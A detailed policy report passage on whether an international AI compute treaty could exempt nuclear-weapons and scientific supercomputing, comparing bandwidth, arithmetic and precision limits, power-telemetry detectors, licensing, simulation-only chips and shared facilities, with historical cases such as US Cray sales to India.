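The annual assessments could probably continue under any of the limits, because the directors can also use surveillance, experiments, old test data and earlier simulations. A calculation that finished late would inform the next year's assessment. But one that takes three years would finish too late to help with a question that arises this year, and the directors might have to report less confidence. For three decades they did this work with machines no faster than Sierra, so El Capitan isn't essential, but a pod has about a sixteenth of Sierra's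 speed (own arithmetic).

Limits would be more likely to delay new and modified warheads, which the laboratories have to certify before the military can rely on them. With slower simulation, the laboratories would have to certify these warheads later or keep their designs closer to ones tested before 1992. Supporters of disarmament might welcome that, but a government that expects to need a new warhead quickly would not. Livermore's head of weapon simulation has named that need for speed as one reason for El Capitan.

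### The Mission system

Los Alamos is replacing Crossroads with a machine called Mission, which will do only classified work. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes the machine's three partitions. Nvidia is the source for the number of CPUs.

| Partition | Hardware | Simulation | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
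| Ranger | 2,300 Vera CPUs | the largest and most complex 3D problems | none listed |
| Sandstone | nodes of four Rubin GPUs | moderate-scale 3D problems | training, including models above 500 billion parameters |
| Starlight | racks of 72 Rubin GPUs | strongly scaled problems | inference with frontier models, AI agents |

Los Alamos National Laboratory expected Starlight in November 2026, Ranger and Sandstone in September 2027, and the start of classified production in March 2028. In July 2026 it still expected Starlight's two racks later that year. There appears to have been no public announcement of their arrival by 5 December, although the laboratory could have received them without announcing it.

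Sandstone and Starlight, which are for AI as well as simulation, would need an exemption from a limit on accelerators, but Ranger would not. Training a model that uses 500 billion parameters for every token would exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP after about 330 billion tokens, roughly 2 percent of the text used to train Apertus. A mixture-of-experts model could process more text before reaching the limit. Starlight is meant for inference, but if its racks are full, it has 144 GPUs, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in about nine days at 8-bit precision and half of peak speed (all own arithmetic).

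A rule that exempted "simulation only" would also have to define simulation. Los Alamos plans to use AI models for part of the work in its simulations, and AI agents to choose and launch simulations and analyse the results. A legitimate weapons project could therefore include AI training and inference. Mission will also run several users' workloads at once (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), so an inspector who knew only that the machine was busy would learn little about what it was running.

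### Other nuclear-armed states

Britain and France also maintain warheads without nuclear explosions. France stopped testing in 1996 and now uses supercomputers and experiments at a large laser near Bordeaux. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment runs its own simulations, and the two countries share an X-ray facility in France for experiments on materials. Both would probably ask for the same exemption as the United States.

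Russia and China don't publish enough about their weapons computing for an estimate like the one for El Capitan, and neither do India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. North Korea's 2017 test is the most recent one listed in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Testing Moratorium Passes a Milestone*. Russia and China both say they observe a testing moratorium, but the Hoover Institution notes that neither has defined what it counts as a nuclear test. The US government believes that China carried out a muffled nuclear test in June 2020 and that Russia has conducted experiments with some nuclear yield.

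According to the Congressional Research Service, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, argues that the United States has much better computational tools and far more test data than Russia and China. If so, a limit without exemptions would take away the American advantage in computing, and renewed testing would then let Russia and China catch up on test data. The United States therefore has a strong reason to insist on an exemption, and China has a reason to object to one that preserves the American lead.

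### Secrecy and fairness

There are serious reasons to keep inspectors away from these machines. The programs and their input files contain weapon designs, and even the length and size of a job might reveal what a laboratory is working on. Inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons could learn information that non-proliferation rules are meant to keep from spreading.

But an exemption without inspection would favour states that have nuclear weapons. Germany would have to open JUPITER to inspectors, while the United States could keep El Capitan closed, even though it is almost twice as fast as JUPITER for AI training. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already gives five states a special status, and the exemption would extend their privilege to AI. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea also have nuclear weapons but are not among the five. Exempting them would reward them for building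 those weapons, while refusing would give them a reason to stay out of the AI agreement.

The MIRI draft's lighter arrangements for sensitive sites leave much of this unresolved. The coalition's two leaders both have weapons laboratories to protect, so other members might doubt that these arrangements would be effective.

### Managed access

Under managed access, inspectors may enter a sensitive site, but the host may hide secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this in challenge inspections, which one member can demand at another's site. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and restrict inspectors to randomly chosen rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to show in other ways that it is complying.

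Inspectors could use this approach to count chips, identify their type and check seals on network cables, but it would be much less useful for finding out what the chips are doing. The convention lets a host log off computers, which does little to hinder inspectors at a chemical plant but would hide most of the evidence at a supercomputing centre. El Capitan could also finish a run of 10^24 FLOP before inspectors arrived. Regular visits would be more likely to catch a two-month run of 10^26 FLOP, if inspectors could see any evidence of the workload.

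That evidence might come from an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and displays only a yes or no. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed such devices to check material from warheads, but never put them into use. The host has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to trust that the host hasn't altered it. A device that monitored a computer would also have to recognise training among many kinds of legitimate work, which is harder than recognising plutonium.

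There is some precedent for visits. Foreign officials have toured American stewardship facilities in Nevada, and the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site’s New Role* describes an invited visit by non-governmental experts. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites with China in October 2026. Such visits could build the trust that managed access needs. But a host can choose what invited visitors see and when, so a treaty would have to give inspectors a right of access.

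### A national quota

An agreement could instead allow each country a fixed amount of unmonitored computing capacity, including its nuclear weapons computers. A country that wanted a larger classified computer would have to give up unmonitored capacity elsewhere. Inspectors would only have to count chips, which managed access allows.

The quota would have to be large to be useful. El Capitan alone equals about 44,000 H100s in 16-bit speed, and Livermore has other weapons machines. ExchangeMonitor's *Lawrence Livermore deploys Lynx supercomputer for stockpile stewardship* (2026) reports that one of them, a cluster called Lynx, went into production in June. If all 193 members of the United Nations had a quota the size of El Capitan, they could together hide 8.5 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times the capacity of Amazon's cluster for Anthropic (own arithmetic). Giving the quota only to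 nuclear-armed states would avoid this but bring back the unfairness.

A quota also doesn't control how a country uses its exempt machines, only how much computing they can do in a given time. El Capitan would need almost two years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so a quota of its size might be tolerable under a treaty that bans training only above that level, but it would be nearly useless for enforcing the MIRI draft's limit.

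### Removing the AI hardware

Mission's design suggests a cleaner division, in which a treaty could exempt CPU partitions like Ranger and prohibit or monitor the GPU partitions. CPUs can also train AI models, but 2,300 of them would be a small machine for training.

The loss would fall on work that runs well on GPUs. Los Alamos expects Sandstone to run simulations of a single kind of physics 13 times as fast as Crossroads, and Ranger to run the laboratories' full range of programs about three times as fast per node. Livermore has no separate GPU partition to remove, because every compute node of El Capitan uses the same chips, which combine CPUs and GPUs. The laboratory would have to buy another machine and move its codes back to CPUs.

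Chips designed for simulation may not solve the problem either. Nvidia plans to sell one called Rubin HPC in 2028, with over 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with about 28,000 in the ordinary Rubin. But those cores can also run language models (Deutscher 2026, *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*). Nvidia has not said how fast the chip will be at AI. A chip designed to be bad at AI would have a small market and probably a high price. Los Alamos has tried to avoid that by adapting commercial products to its needs.

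Los Alamos could also move its AI training to Vision, Mission's unclassified sister machine, which will have similar AI capabilities. Inspectors could watch training there without seeing weapons codes. This would work for general scientific models, but a model trained on classified weapons data would have to stay on a classified machine.

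## Can any threshold separate frontier AI training from other work?

If some threshold stopped frontier training without affecting weapons codes or climate models, a treaty would not have to exempt them. Most proposals base the threshold on bandwidth. A bandwidth limit separates ordinary training from running chatbots very well, but many simulations need about as much bandwidth as training, and some need more. A limit on arithmetic might suit scientific machines better, although nobody seems to have tested one.

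### Where the 1 Mbit/s limit comes from

The isolated-pod limit comes from an example that Scher and Thiergart worked out for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained this model in groups of 128 H100s. Each group processed its share of the text in 6.2 seconds, then exchanged gradients with the other groups. At two bytes per parameter, the traffic in each direction was

$$\frac{405 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{6.2\ \text{s}} \approx 131\ \text{GB/s}$$

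For inference, they started from Meta's figure of 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs, which makes 40,000 on 128. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one:

$$40{,}000 \times \frac{17}{8}\ \text{bytes} = 85\ \text{KB/s}$$

By this estimate, training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

Low-communication training reduces that ratio by having copies of a model train separately for many steps before they combine their results, and by compressing what they send. Scher and Thiergart assumed that exchanges could become 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller, which would lower the bandwidth requirement from 131 GB/s to 13.1 MB/s. They wanted to slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold, so they set the limit at 125 KB/s (1 Mbit/s). At that limit, text inference would have about 1.5 times the bandwidth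 it needs.

The combined 10,000-fold saving is a guess. The strongest results on rare exchanges came from models of about a billion parameters or fewer, and the result on compression came from fine-tuning. Nobody had shown that the two savings multiply in a frontier-scale run. The actual saving could be smaller, or better methods could make it larger.

### Faster inference narrows the gap

In SemiAnalysis' May 2026 test of DeepSeek R1, a GPU in the GB200 rack processed up to 14,659 tokens per second, half from prompts and half from answers. A pod of 128 such GPUs would receive about 940,000 tokens per second and send the same number. At 17 bits per token, that is about 16 Mbit/s each way, 16 times the 1 Mbit/s limit (own arithmetic).

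Scher and Thiergart expected that compression could shrink tokens to less than one bit each, just enough for this traffic to fit through the link. That seems optimistic for a busy service, because ordinary compression programs need roughly 8 to 10 bits per token of English text. Doing much better would require running a language model at both ends of the link.

Newer GPUs also train faster, so they exchange gradients more often. The table assumes that a GPU in the GB200 rack trains 2.3 times as fast as an H100, in line with its computing capacity. The last column and both ratios are this report's own calculations.

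| Traffic per pod, each way | H100, 2024 estimate | GB200, 2026 speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Text inference | 85 KB/s | 2 MB/s |
| Ordinary pretraining, Llama 405B | 131 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Low-communication pretraining, Llama 405B | 13 MB/s | 30 MB/s |
| Ordinary pretraining relative to text | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Low-communication pretraining relative to text | 150 | 15 |

To leave the same headroom for text as before, the limit would now have to be about 23 Mbit/s. That would still slow ordinary pretraining about 100,000-fold, but it would slow low-communication pretraining only about tenfold, so a three-month run would take two and a half years (own arithmetic). Such a delay might still deter a violator, but the margin for further improvements in training methods is small.

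Better chips won't necessarily narrow the gap further, because they speed up training as well as inference, but they do make any fixed limit outdated. In Nvidia's benchmark results, Rubin GPUs ran DeepSeek R1 about 75 percent faster than GB300s (own calculation, per GPU), so a pod of Rubins would need a correspondingly faster link.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a much looser cap of 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) for each 72-GPU rack. The company, which wants to build such a system, calculates that text prompts need at most 5 to 6 MB/s per rack, including network overhead, but that prompts with many images could need 30 to 60 MB/s.

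Lucid Computing can accept such a loose cap because it wants to stop only the training of models about ten times larger than today's frontier. A model of that size would not fit in one pod during training, and a router would send requests to pods at random so that they could not easily work together. The company estimates that this would slow training 350-fold or more. An AI system produced that analysis, and nobody has yet built the design. It also doesn't cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or models small enough to train inside a single pod. A 1 Gbit/s cap would not slow the low-communication training in the table for a model that fits in a pod.

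### A prototype on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested a bandwidth limit on real hardware in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project that Scher supervised. They used two cloud servers with two A100 GPUs each, joined by 100 Gbit/s Ethernet. A small program on each server counted the data passing between them.

| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training two language models of 8 and 3.7 billion parameters | 2–3 GB/s |
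| Low-communication training of the larger one | spikes of 150–200 MB/s |
| Text generation | about 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | below 1 MB/s, in widely spaced bursts |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that an inspector and an operator start from a threshold of 1 to 10 Mbit/s and negotiate a different one for unusual workloads. On their own cluster, they set alerts for sustained traffic above 1 MB/s and for more than 2 GB in an hour. The alerts detected the low-communication training, even though it cut the total data sent from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. They also propose 1 MB/s as a hard limit. At that speed, exchanging the larger model's 16 GB gradient once would take more than four hours (own arithmetic).

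Scher and Thiergart had worried that a limit might rule out image and video generation. The prototype eases that concern for a limit of 1 MB/s, but not for the original 1 Mbit/s, because a few GPUs generating images used more than five times that bandwidth.

The text result comes from a very light load, since the servers in the comparison with images and video received one request every two seconds. A busy pod of 128 GPUs would exceed the 1 MB/s limit with text alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training DeepSeek R1 needs about 100,000 times as much bandwidth as inference. Dividing this by the assumed saving of 10,000 leaves a factor of about 10, close to the 15 in the earlier table.

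Operators could easily fake the readings because the monitoring program runs on their own machines. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the company Amodo has separately built a prototype that limits bandwidth in network hardware, which should be harder to defeat.

The main gap for scientific computing is that Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test weather simulation or any other non-AI use of accelerators, as they acknowledge. In the largest run of the weather and climate model ICON, a single chip would use up the hourly allowance of 2 GB in about three seconds (own arithmetic).

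### Training that consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning makes training less dependent on bandwidth. The model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make good answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, and it can take most of the computing time. If it takes 90 percent, and a bandwidth limit makes only the remaining 10 percent a hundred times slower, the whole run takes about 11 times as long, instead of 100 times (own arithmetic).

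Scher and Thiergart expected a similar problem if developers came to use most of their computing power to generate training text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add methods that train only a small share of a model's parameters and so exchange less data. They leave open whether bandwidth limits would stop any of this work. Until that is known, the limits are best understood as a barrier to pretraining.

### Science and AI on one scale

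The next table compares scientific and AI workloads on the same scale, assuming that each large job runs across several pods of 128 accelerators and counting only the data that leaves a pod. The science rows use the inputs from each program's earlier estimate, and the image row scales up Lucid Computing's figures from 72 GPUs. All the figures are this report's own arithmetic, except the two pretraining rates.

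| Work | Accelerators per job | Traffic leaving each pod |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice QCD, 32⁴ points per chip | 16 to over 1,000 | 1,000 GB/s |
| Ordinary pretraining, Llama 405B on H100s | about 16,000 | 131 GB/s |
| Molecular dynamics, 23 million atoms | 1,152 | 27 GB/s |
| ICON at 1.25 km | 2,048 to 20,480 | 5–7 GB/s |
| Inference with many images in the prompts | 72 | 50–110 MB/s |
| Video generation | a few | tens of MB/s at most |
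| Low-communication pretraining, Llama 405B on H100s | thousands | 13 MB/s |
| Text inference, DeepSeek R1 | 32 | 2 MB/s |
| Reinforcement learning | varies widely | between text inference and pretraining |

Bandwidth clearly separates text inference from ordinary pretraining, but prompts full of images can need more bandwidth than low-communication training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could keep image services in separate pods under closer supervision.

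No bandwidth limit can restrict AI pretraining without also restricting lattice QCD, which needs about eight times as much bandwidth.

Molecular dynamics needs less bandwidth than pretraining on average, but its data must arrive in short bursts between calculations. If the program can't compute during transfers, keeping its slowdown below 20 percent would take about 135 GB/s per pod. Llama's training used almost the same amount (own arithmetic).

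Climate models leave only a narrow range for a threshold. Again assuming no overlap between communication and computation, a link of 26 GB/s per pod would limit ICON's loss to about 20 percent on 2,048 chips and slow ordinary Llama pretraining about fivefold (own arithmetic). But low-communication training needs only about 1/2,000 of that bandwidth, so the limit would hinder only developers who made no effort to reduce their traffic.

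A latency limit would be even worse for science. In Bonato and colleagues' model, a millisecond of latency made Grok-1's training steps about three times as long. The same latency would make a 150 µs GROMACS step about 40 times as long (own arithmetic, for six communication stages).

Cluster size doesn't separate frontier AI training from other work either, at least at low thresholds. ICON has run on more chips than Meta used for Llama 405B, and on five times as many as the Swiss developers used for Apertus. A high threshold works better, since all seven installed science machines compared earlier are slower than the 10^20 operations per second in President Biden's revoked reporting rule. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster just under that speed would need about 2.4 years to perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of today's largest training runs. But it could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month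 and the MIRI draft's 10^24 in seven hours (own arithmetic). The planned Solstice machine would also run at more than twice the threshold speed.

### Limiting arithmetic instead

Scientific programs differ much more from AI training in how much arithmetic each chip performs per second. During Llama's training, each H100 performed about 400 trillion operations per second. An H100 applying the Dirac operator in lattice QCD performs about 3 trillion (our calculation from the earlier inputs), because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

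If a treaty capped each chip at 10 trillion operations per second, lattice QCD would run no slower, and climate models would probably slow down only a little, since they also spend most of their time moving data. Llama's training would take 40 times as long. JUPITER would need at least 49 days instead of 30 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP, and more than 13 years to perform 10^26 (own arithmetic).

A cap on arithmetic speed would still harm some science, because AI weather models and programs that multiply large dense matrices use much more of a chip's arithmetic speed. It would also be a poor choice for inference. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so a GPU in the fastest SemiAnalysis test performed about 10^15 operations per second (own arithmetic). A bandwidth limit would therefore suit companies that serve text, although simulation centres would be better off with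 the cap on arithmetic.

Restricting numerical precision would have a similar effect. AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, while many simulations need 64-bit ones. If El Capitan's chips could perform only 64-bit arithmetic, 10^24 FLOP would take about ten days instead of 16 hours (own arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation). But molecular dynamics and lattice QCD do much of their work with 32-bit numbers, and some solvers run faster by using 16-bit numbers for part of the calculation. The rule would have to allow these programs some low-precision arithmetic, but not enough for training.

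Of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, only the two from MIRI include limits on the rate or precision of arithmetic. Enforcement is a large part of the difficulty. A network limit can be enforced in a box that inspectors can see, but a limit on arithmetic has to work inside the chip. According to Ansari, H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and they have little protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

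### Recognising training from power and telemetry

Inspectors could also leave the machines unrestricted and try to recognise training while it runs. A building's total power use can reveal a large computing centre, but Ansari notes that it can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or molecular dynamics without other evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) simulates a facility with one dominant workload, either training or inference, over a background of smaller AI jobs. A science centre running hundreds of unrelated programs would look quite different.

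Measurements on individual chips are better at separating training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy across nine GPU models. It was less accurate when someone had disguised the training in unfamiliar ways. It also needs readings that the operator can't falsify.

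In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power cable to measure its current. From five-second recordings of one H200, they distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Training stands out because each step ends with an update of the model's parameters. During the update, the chip mostly waits for memory, so its current drops briefly.

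Neither study included the programs most likely to be mistaken for AI training. Only 65 of Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs were scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies attracting each other. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI workloads were an idle GPU and small building blocks such as sorting and matrix multiplication. A full climate model switches between computing, waiting for memory and exchanging data many times a second, so it might produce dips in current like those of training. Testing this would require recordings of real scientific programs.

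Even a low rate of false alarms would burden a busy centre. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training in about 3 percent of its 30-second samples. If the same share of whole jobs triggered an alarm, Perlmutter would have had about 3,600 false alarms in July 2024 (own arithmetic). An inspector could require several alarms in a row before investigating, but a program that resembled training would keep triggering them.

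Traffic patterns might help distinguish AI training from simulations. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier learned to recognise the collective operations of multi-GPU training, while many simulations rely mainly on halo exchanges between neighbouring chips. This difference is useful as evidence but would not work as a physical restriction. A network that connected only neighbouring chips could still carry the ring version of the allreduce, and Google's training chips already use neighbour-to-neighbour links. Some simulations, including spectral weather models and molecular dynamics with long-range forces, also need data from across the whole system.

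Another approach is to record a facility's permitted work in advance and investigate anything that looks different. Scher and Thiergart proposed this, and Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) tested it on one H200 GPU with a small language model. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it depended on a complete record of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the record, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the GPU's idle time.

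This method could suit a weather service that runs the same model every day. It would be much less practical at a university centre, where researchers constantly change their programs and each new one could trigger an alert. Inspectors would also need temporary access to the code to confirm what they were recording, which a weapons laboratory would probably refuse.

A detector that never misclassified a simulation as AI training would still flag plenty of permitted training. AERIS, Argonne's AI weather model, trained on nearly all of the Aurora supercomputer, and its power use may closely resemble a language model's. To decide whether such a run broke an agreement, inspectors would need to know the model's purpose and how much computation it had used.

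## Could licences or shared facilities protect tightly coupled science?

No threshold or detector reliably separates simulations from AI training, so a treaty that protects science would need a way to approve exceptions. It could let large science machines run under monitoring, license particular programs, allow only simulation chips that are poor at AI, or move the work to international centres. Any of these could preserve most tightly coupled research. If only one were used, a violator who controlled a large machine could reach 10^24 FLOP in hours or days, but combining simulation chips with several separate sites could extend that to months.

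| Design | Who approves | What inspectors check | Main cost to scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered clusters | treaty body registers each machine | chips, cables, signs of AI training | slow approval of AI methods |
| Licensed codes or projects | treaty body or national agency approves each program | programs, users, logs | delay when code changes, loss of secrecy |
| Simulation-only chips | treaty body approves the design once | chips at the factory and on site | expensive hardware, little AI |
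| International centres | board of member states allocates time | everything the centre runs | queues, dependence on the host |

### Registered clusters

Current treaty proposals contain little about scientific computing. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals into categories, none of which is an exemption for science. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, four include prior approval of training runs, and two include licences for developers or users.

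The MIRI draft would let registered supercomputers keep running and would give each country 120 days to register its clusters. The technical body would base its checks on how likely each cluster is to run AI, so a weather service could face lighter checks than a former AI training site.

Registration itself would reduce computing time only slightly. Scher and colleagues, for example, would require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. If 5 percent of the chips in a 24,000-chip machine fail each year and each replacement takes two weeks, about 46 chips, or 0.2 percent, are missing at any time (own arithmetic).

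Scientists who use AI would have more trouble. The draft counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters as training. Its monitoring threshold is 10^22 FLOP, which 128 H100s would pass in a little over two days (own calculation, assuming 40 percent utilisation). For training runs above that threshold, scientists would have to submit their code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country could refuse.

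This would affect lattice QCD, where physicists are starting to use AI at almost every stage. Aarts and colleagues describe neural networks designed around the symmetries of the theory, and generative models that learn from existing configurations to propose new ones. A list written with language models in mind might omit both. The head of the technical body could also authorise runs above 10^24 FLOP for activities considered safe, such as medical technology. Climate isn't among the draft's examples, but a weather model as large as Argonne's AERIS would need this permission.

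Monitoring warns other governments of a violation but doesn't slow the violator. The JUPITER supercomputer would still need only 30 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, as a precedent for continuous surveillance. Those devices track nuclear material and equipment, so they are a weaker precedent for checking which programs a computer runs.

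### Licences for codes and projects

The United States has long experience licensing supercomputers for particular uses. Foreign buyers often had to sign a security safeguard plan, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the standard terms. The computer could run only approved work. Security staff had to inspect programs where necessary, remove any that broke the conditions, and keep usage logs for two years. Nobody could run programs remotely without permission, and US officials could examine the software on short notice. A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, checked in August 2026, still requires such plans.

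A treaty could use a similar process for science. A research group would submit its program, its purpose and the number of chips it needs. Reviewers would read the code, run it on a small problem and sign that version. The centre's scheduler would start only signed programs on large groups of chips, and inspectors would compare the logs with the licences.

Scientific programs are difficult to review because they can change every week. In the late 1990s, US agencies had ten days to object to a proposed computer export. If reviewers took that long over each version of a program that changed weekly, scientists could never run the current one. Scientists could avoid much of this delay by developing on clusters below the 16-H100 threshold and submitting only the version they want for a large run. Reviewers could also approve a set of small changes in advance, as the MIRI draft allows for training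 runs. But some errors appear only on thousands of chips, so centres would need quick approval for short tests.

The US plan also distinguished people who can load or create programs from those who only enter data into an approved one. A climate researcher who changes the CO2 level could belong to the second group and need no new review. Flexible software makes this distinction harder to enforce. For example, ICON's new airflow solver uses Python, so the model comes with an interpreter that could run training software. Reviewers would have to restrict what the interpreter can load. They could let a simulation use a trained neural network as a fixed file, but methods that train the network during the simulation would need closer review.

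Companies would lose more secrecy than university groups would. A drug company's programs and input files could reveal which proteins it is studying, even if inspectors promised confidentiality.

A licence on paper does not change breakout capacity. O'Gara and colleagues propose a stronger version, offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it has a valid cryptographic licence. If licences lapsed after a month, JUPITER's operator could still exceed 10^24 FLOP but could not finish the four-month run needed for 10^26. Ansari describes a related design in which the chip's allowance shrinks as it computes, which would suit simulations that do little arithmetic per hour. On-chip controls of this kind still lack working prototypes.

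### The Cray sales to India

India's attempts to buy American supercomputers show how licences can work at one site and still fail to limit a country's computing. In the mid-1980s India wanted a Cray to forecast the monsoon, but US officials feared it could be used to design nuclear weapons. Negotiators took about a year to reach a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reports that a final agreement followed ten months later, after India accepted a machine with one processor instead of two. A minister told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, that the smaller machine met the country's needs.

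The restrictions appear to have held. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) says that the computer stayed under direct US security at a New Delhi weather centre until 1994. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites an Indian press report that guards turned back scientists who wanted to use it for work on combat aircraft and missiles.

A second sale collapsed in December 1992, when India withdrew after the US government had argued over safeguards for two years. Cray had already built the $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science. Meanwhile, India had spent about the same amount developing its own supercomputer, PARAM, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. According to Auerbach, the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered. India could use it for nuclear work without restrictions, and it sold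 machines abroad, including to two Russian research institutes.

PARAM was not an easy replacement for a Cray in weather forecasting. An engineer who had helped adapt the forecasting program told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. He then worked for the company selling Crays, and PARAM's chief developer disputed his account.

Gary Milhollin, whose Wisconsin Project campaigned against such exports, considered the policy vindicated because India had to develop a computer itself. But the US government soon relaxed the policy. IBM installed a supercomputer at the same institute in 1994 and had made it four times as fast by June 1997, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?*.

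A treaty would have two advantages over the controls on India. India got around those controls by linking common processors, which would be harder to do with modern AI chips because few companies make them and the MIRI draft would track their production. The treaty would also bind the suppliers. But a university machine with hundreds of users is much harder to supervise than a national weather service. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* singles out universities for closer scrutiny, especially if outsiders can run their own programs remotely.

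### Occasional inspections

Occasional visits worked much less well than on-site guards. From November 1997, US law required officials to check every high-performance computer exported to countries of concern. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that officials had checked 104 of the 390 computers exported in the first year. They had checked only one of the 191 in China, which allowed no visits until June 1998. Visiting officials could confirm where a computer was but had limited ability to determine how it was used.

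The licensing figures suggest that paperwork could stop more science than refusals would. Between February 1998 and March 1999, agencies demanded licences for 101 of 938 proposed computer exports. They approved 16 and denied 6. They returned the other 79 applications without a decision, often because information was missing, which in effect blocked the sales. Some exporters then supplied computers just below the speed limit.

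Even a proven violation could be hard to reverse. Russia evaded the rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), the United States demanded them back but after two years accepted their transfer to a commercial centre in the same town.

The speed limits also became outdated quickly. In 1992 computers needed a licence above 195 million theoretical operations per second. By 2002 the limit for countries such as China and India was 190,000 million, and by 2004 an ordinary desktop computer reached 6,000 to 12,000 million.

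### Chips that suit simulation but not AI

Licences would matter less if scientific computers were bad at training AI models. Most of an H100's speed at low precision comes from units that multiply matrices. A chip with the same memory and links, but without those units or any faster mode for numbers shorter than 32 bits, would reach about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second. The H100 reaches 989 trillion at 16 bits, so training would take about 15 times as long on the other chip (own arithmetic from Nvidia's specifications). Climate models and lattice QCD would lose little speed because memory speed mostly limits them.

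The treaty body would approve the chip's design once, then inspectors would test samples and count chips. They would not need to read anyone's code, so this option would protect secrecy best. Leaving the matrix units out would be safer than locking them, because users may get around a lock. Nvidia once limited cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards, and users eventually bypassed the limit.

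The hardware would be expensive. If development cost $500 million and laboratories bought 50,000 chips, development would add $10,000 to the cost of each chip (own arithmetic with an assumed development cost). For comparison, an H100 was priced at about $31,000 in 2025. Scientists would also need other machines for AI weather models and for solvers that use 16-bit arithmetic.

Under the MIRI draft, using weaker chips would do little to raise the number allowed. The draft's computing threshold would allow 116 of these chips, but its memory limit would allow only 16 because each has 80 GB (own arithmetic). A treaty would need a separate memory limit for approved simulation chips.

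The market is moving away from chips suited to 64-bit simulation. Counting matrix units, an H100 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, a B200 roughly 40 trillion and a B300 little more than one trillion. Rubin returns to about 33 trillion. Nvidia also offers software that builds 64-bit results from many low-precision operations, but it needs the low-precision units that a simulation-only chip would leave out. Nvidia's planned Rubin HPC chip may restore some 64-bit speed.

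Strong 64-bit arithmetic also raises the older worry about nuclear weapons. In December 2005, the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, adopted a measure of computer speed that counts 64-bit operations. A chip designed to satisfy an AI treaty could therefore be harder to export to countries such as India and Pakistan.

### Sharing machines and results

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a common model for an international centre. Its member states jointly fund it, and its founding convention excludes military work and requires open publication. But a government that seized a supercomputer could start training a language model on it the same day, whereas it could use CERN's collider for little except physics.

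EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, is a closer comparison. It shares the cost of machines such as JUPITER with national governments. A national centre runs each machine, and researchers from participating countries apply for time through peer review. Approval can take months, which is acceptable for a climate study planned in advance. EuroHPC doesn't show whether rivals would trust a shared machine, because its members already cooperate closely. It also offers computing time for AI training, so a treaty centre would need stricter rules.

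Lattice physicists go further and share finished computations. Their International Lattice Data Grid connects storage sites in several regions through a common catalogue, so other groups can find and reuse configurations. According to Aarts and colleagues, collections of configurations can stay useful for more than a decade. If ten groups share one collection that takes 120 exaflop-hours to produce, they use 1,080 fewer exaflop-hours than if each produced its own. Sending a thousand configurations of 98 GB each at 10 Gbit/s would take 22 hours (own arithmetic).

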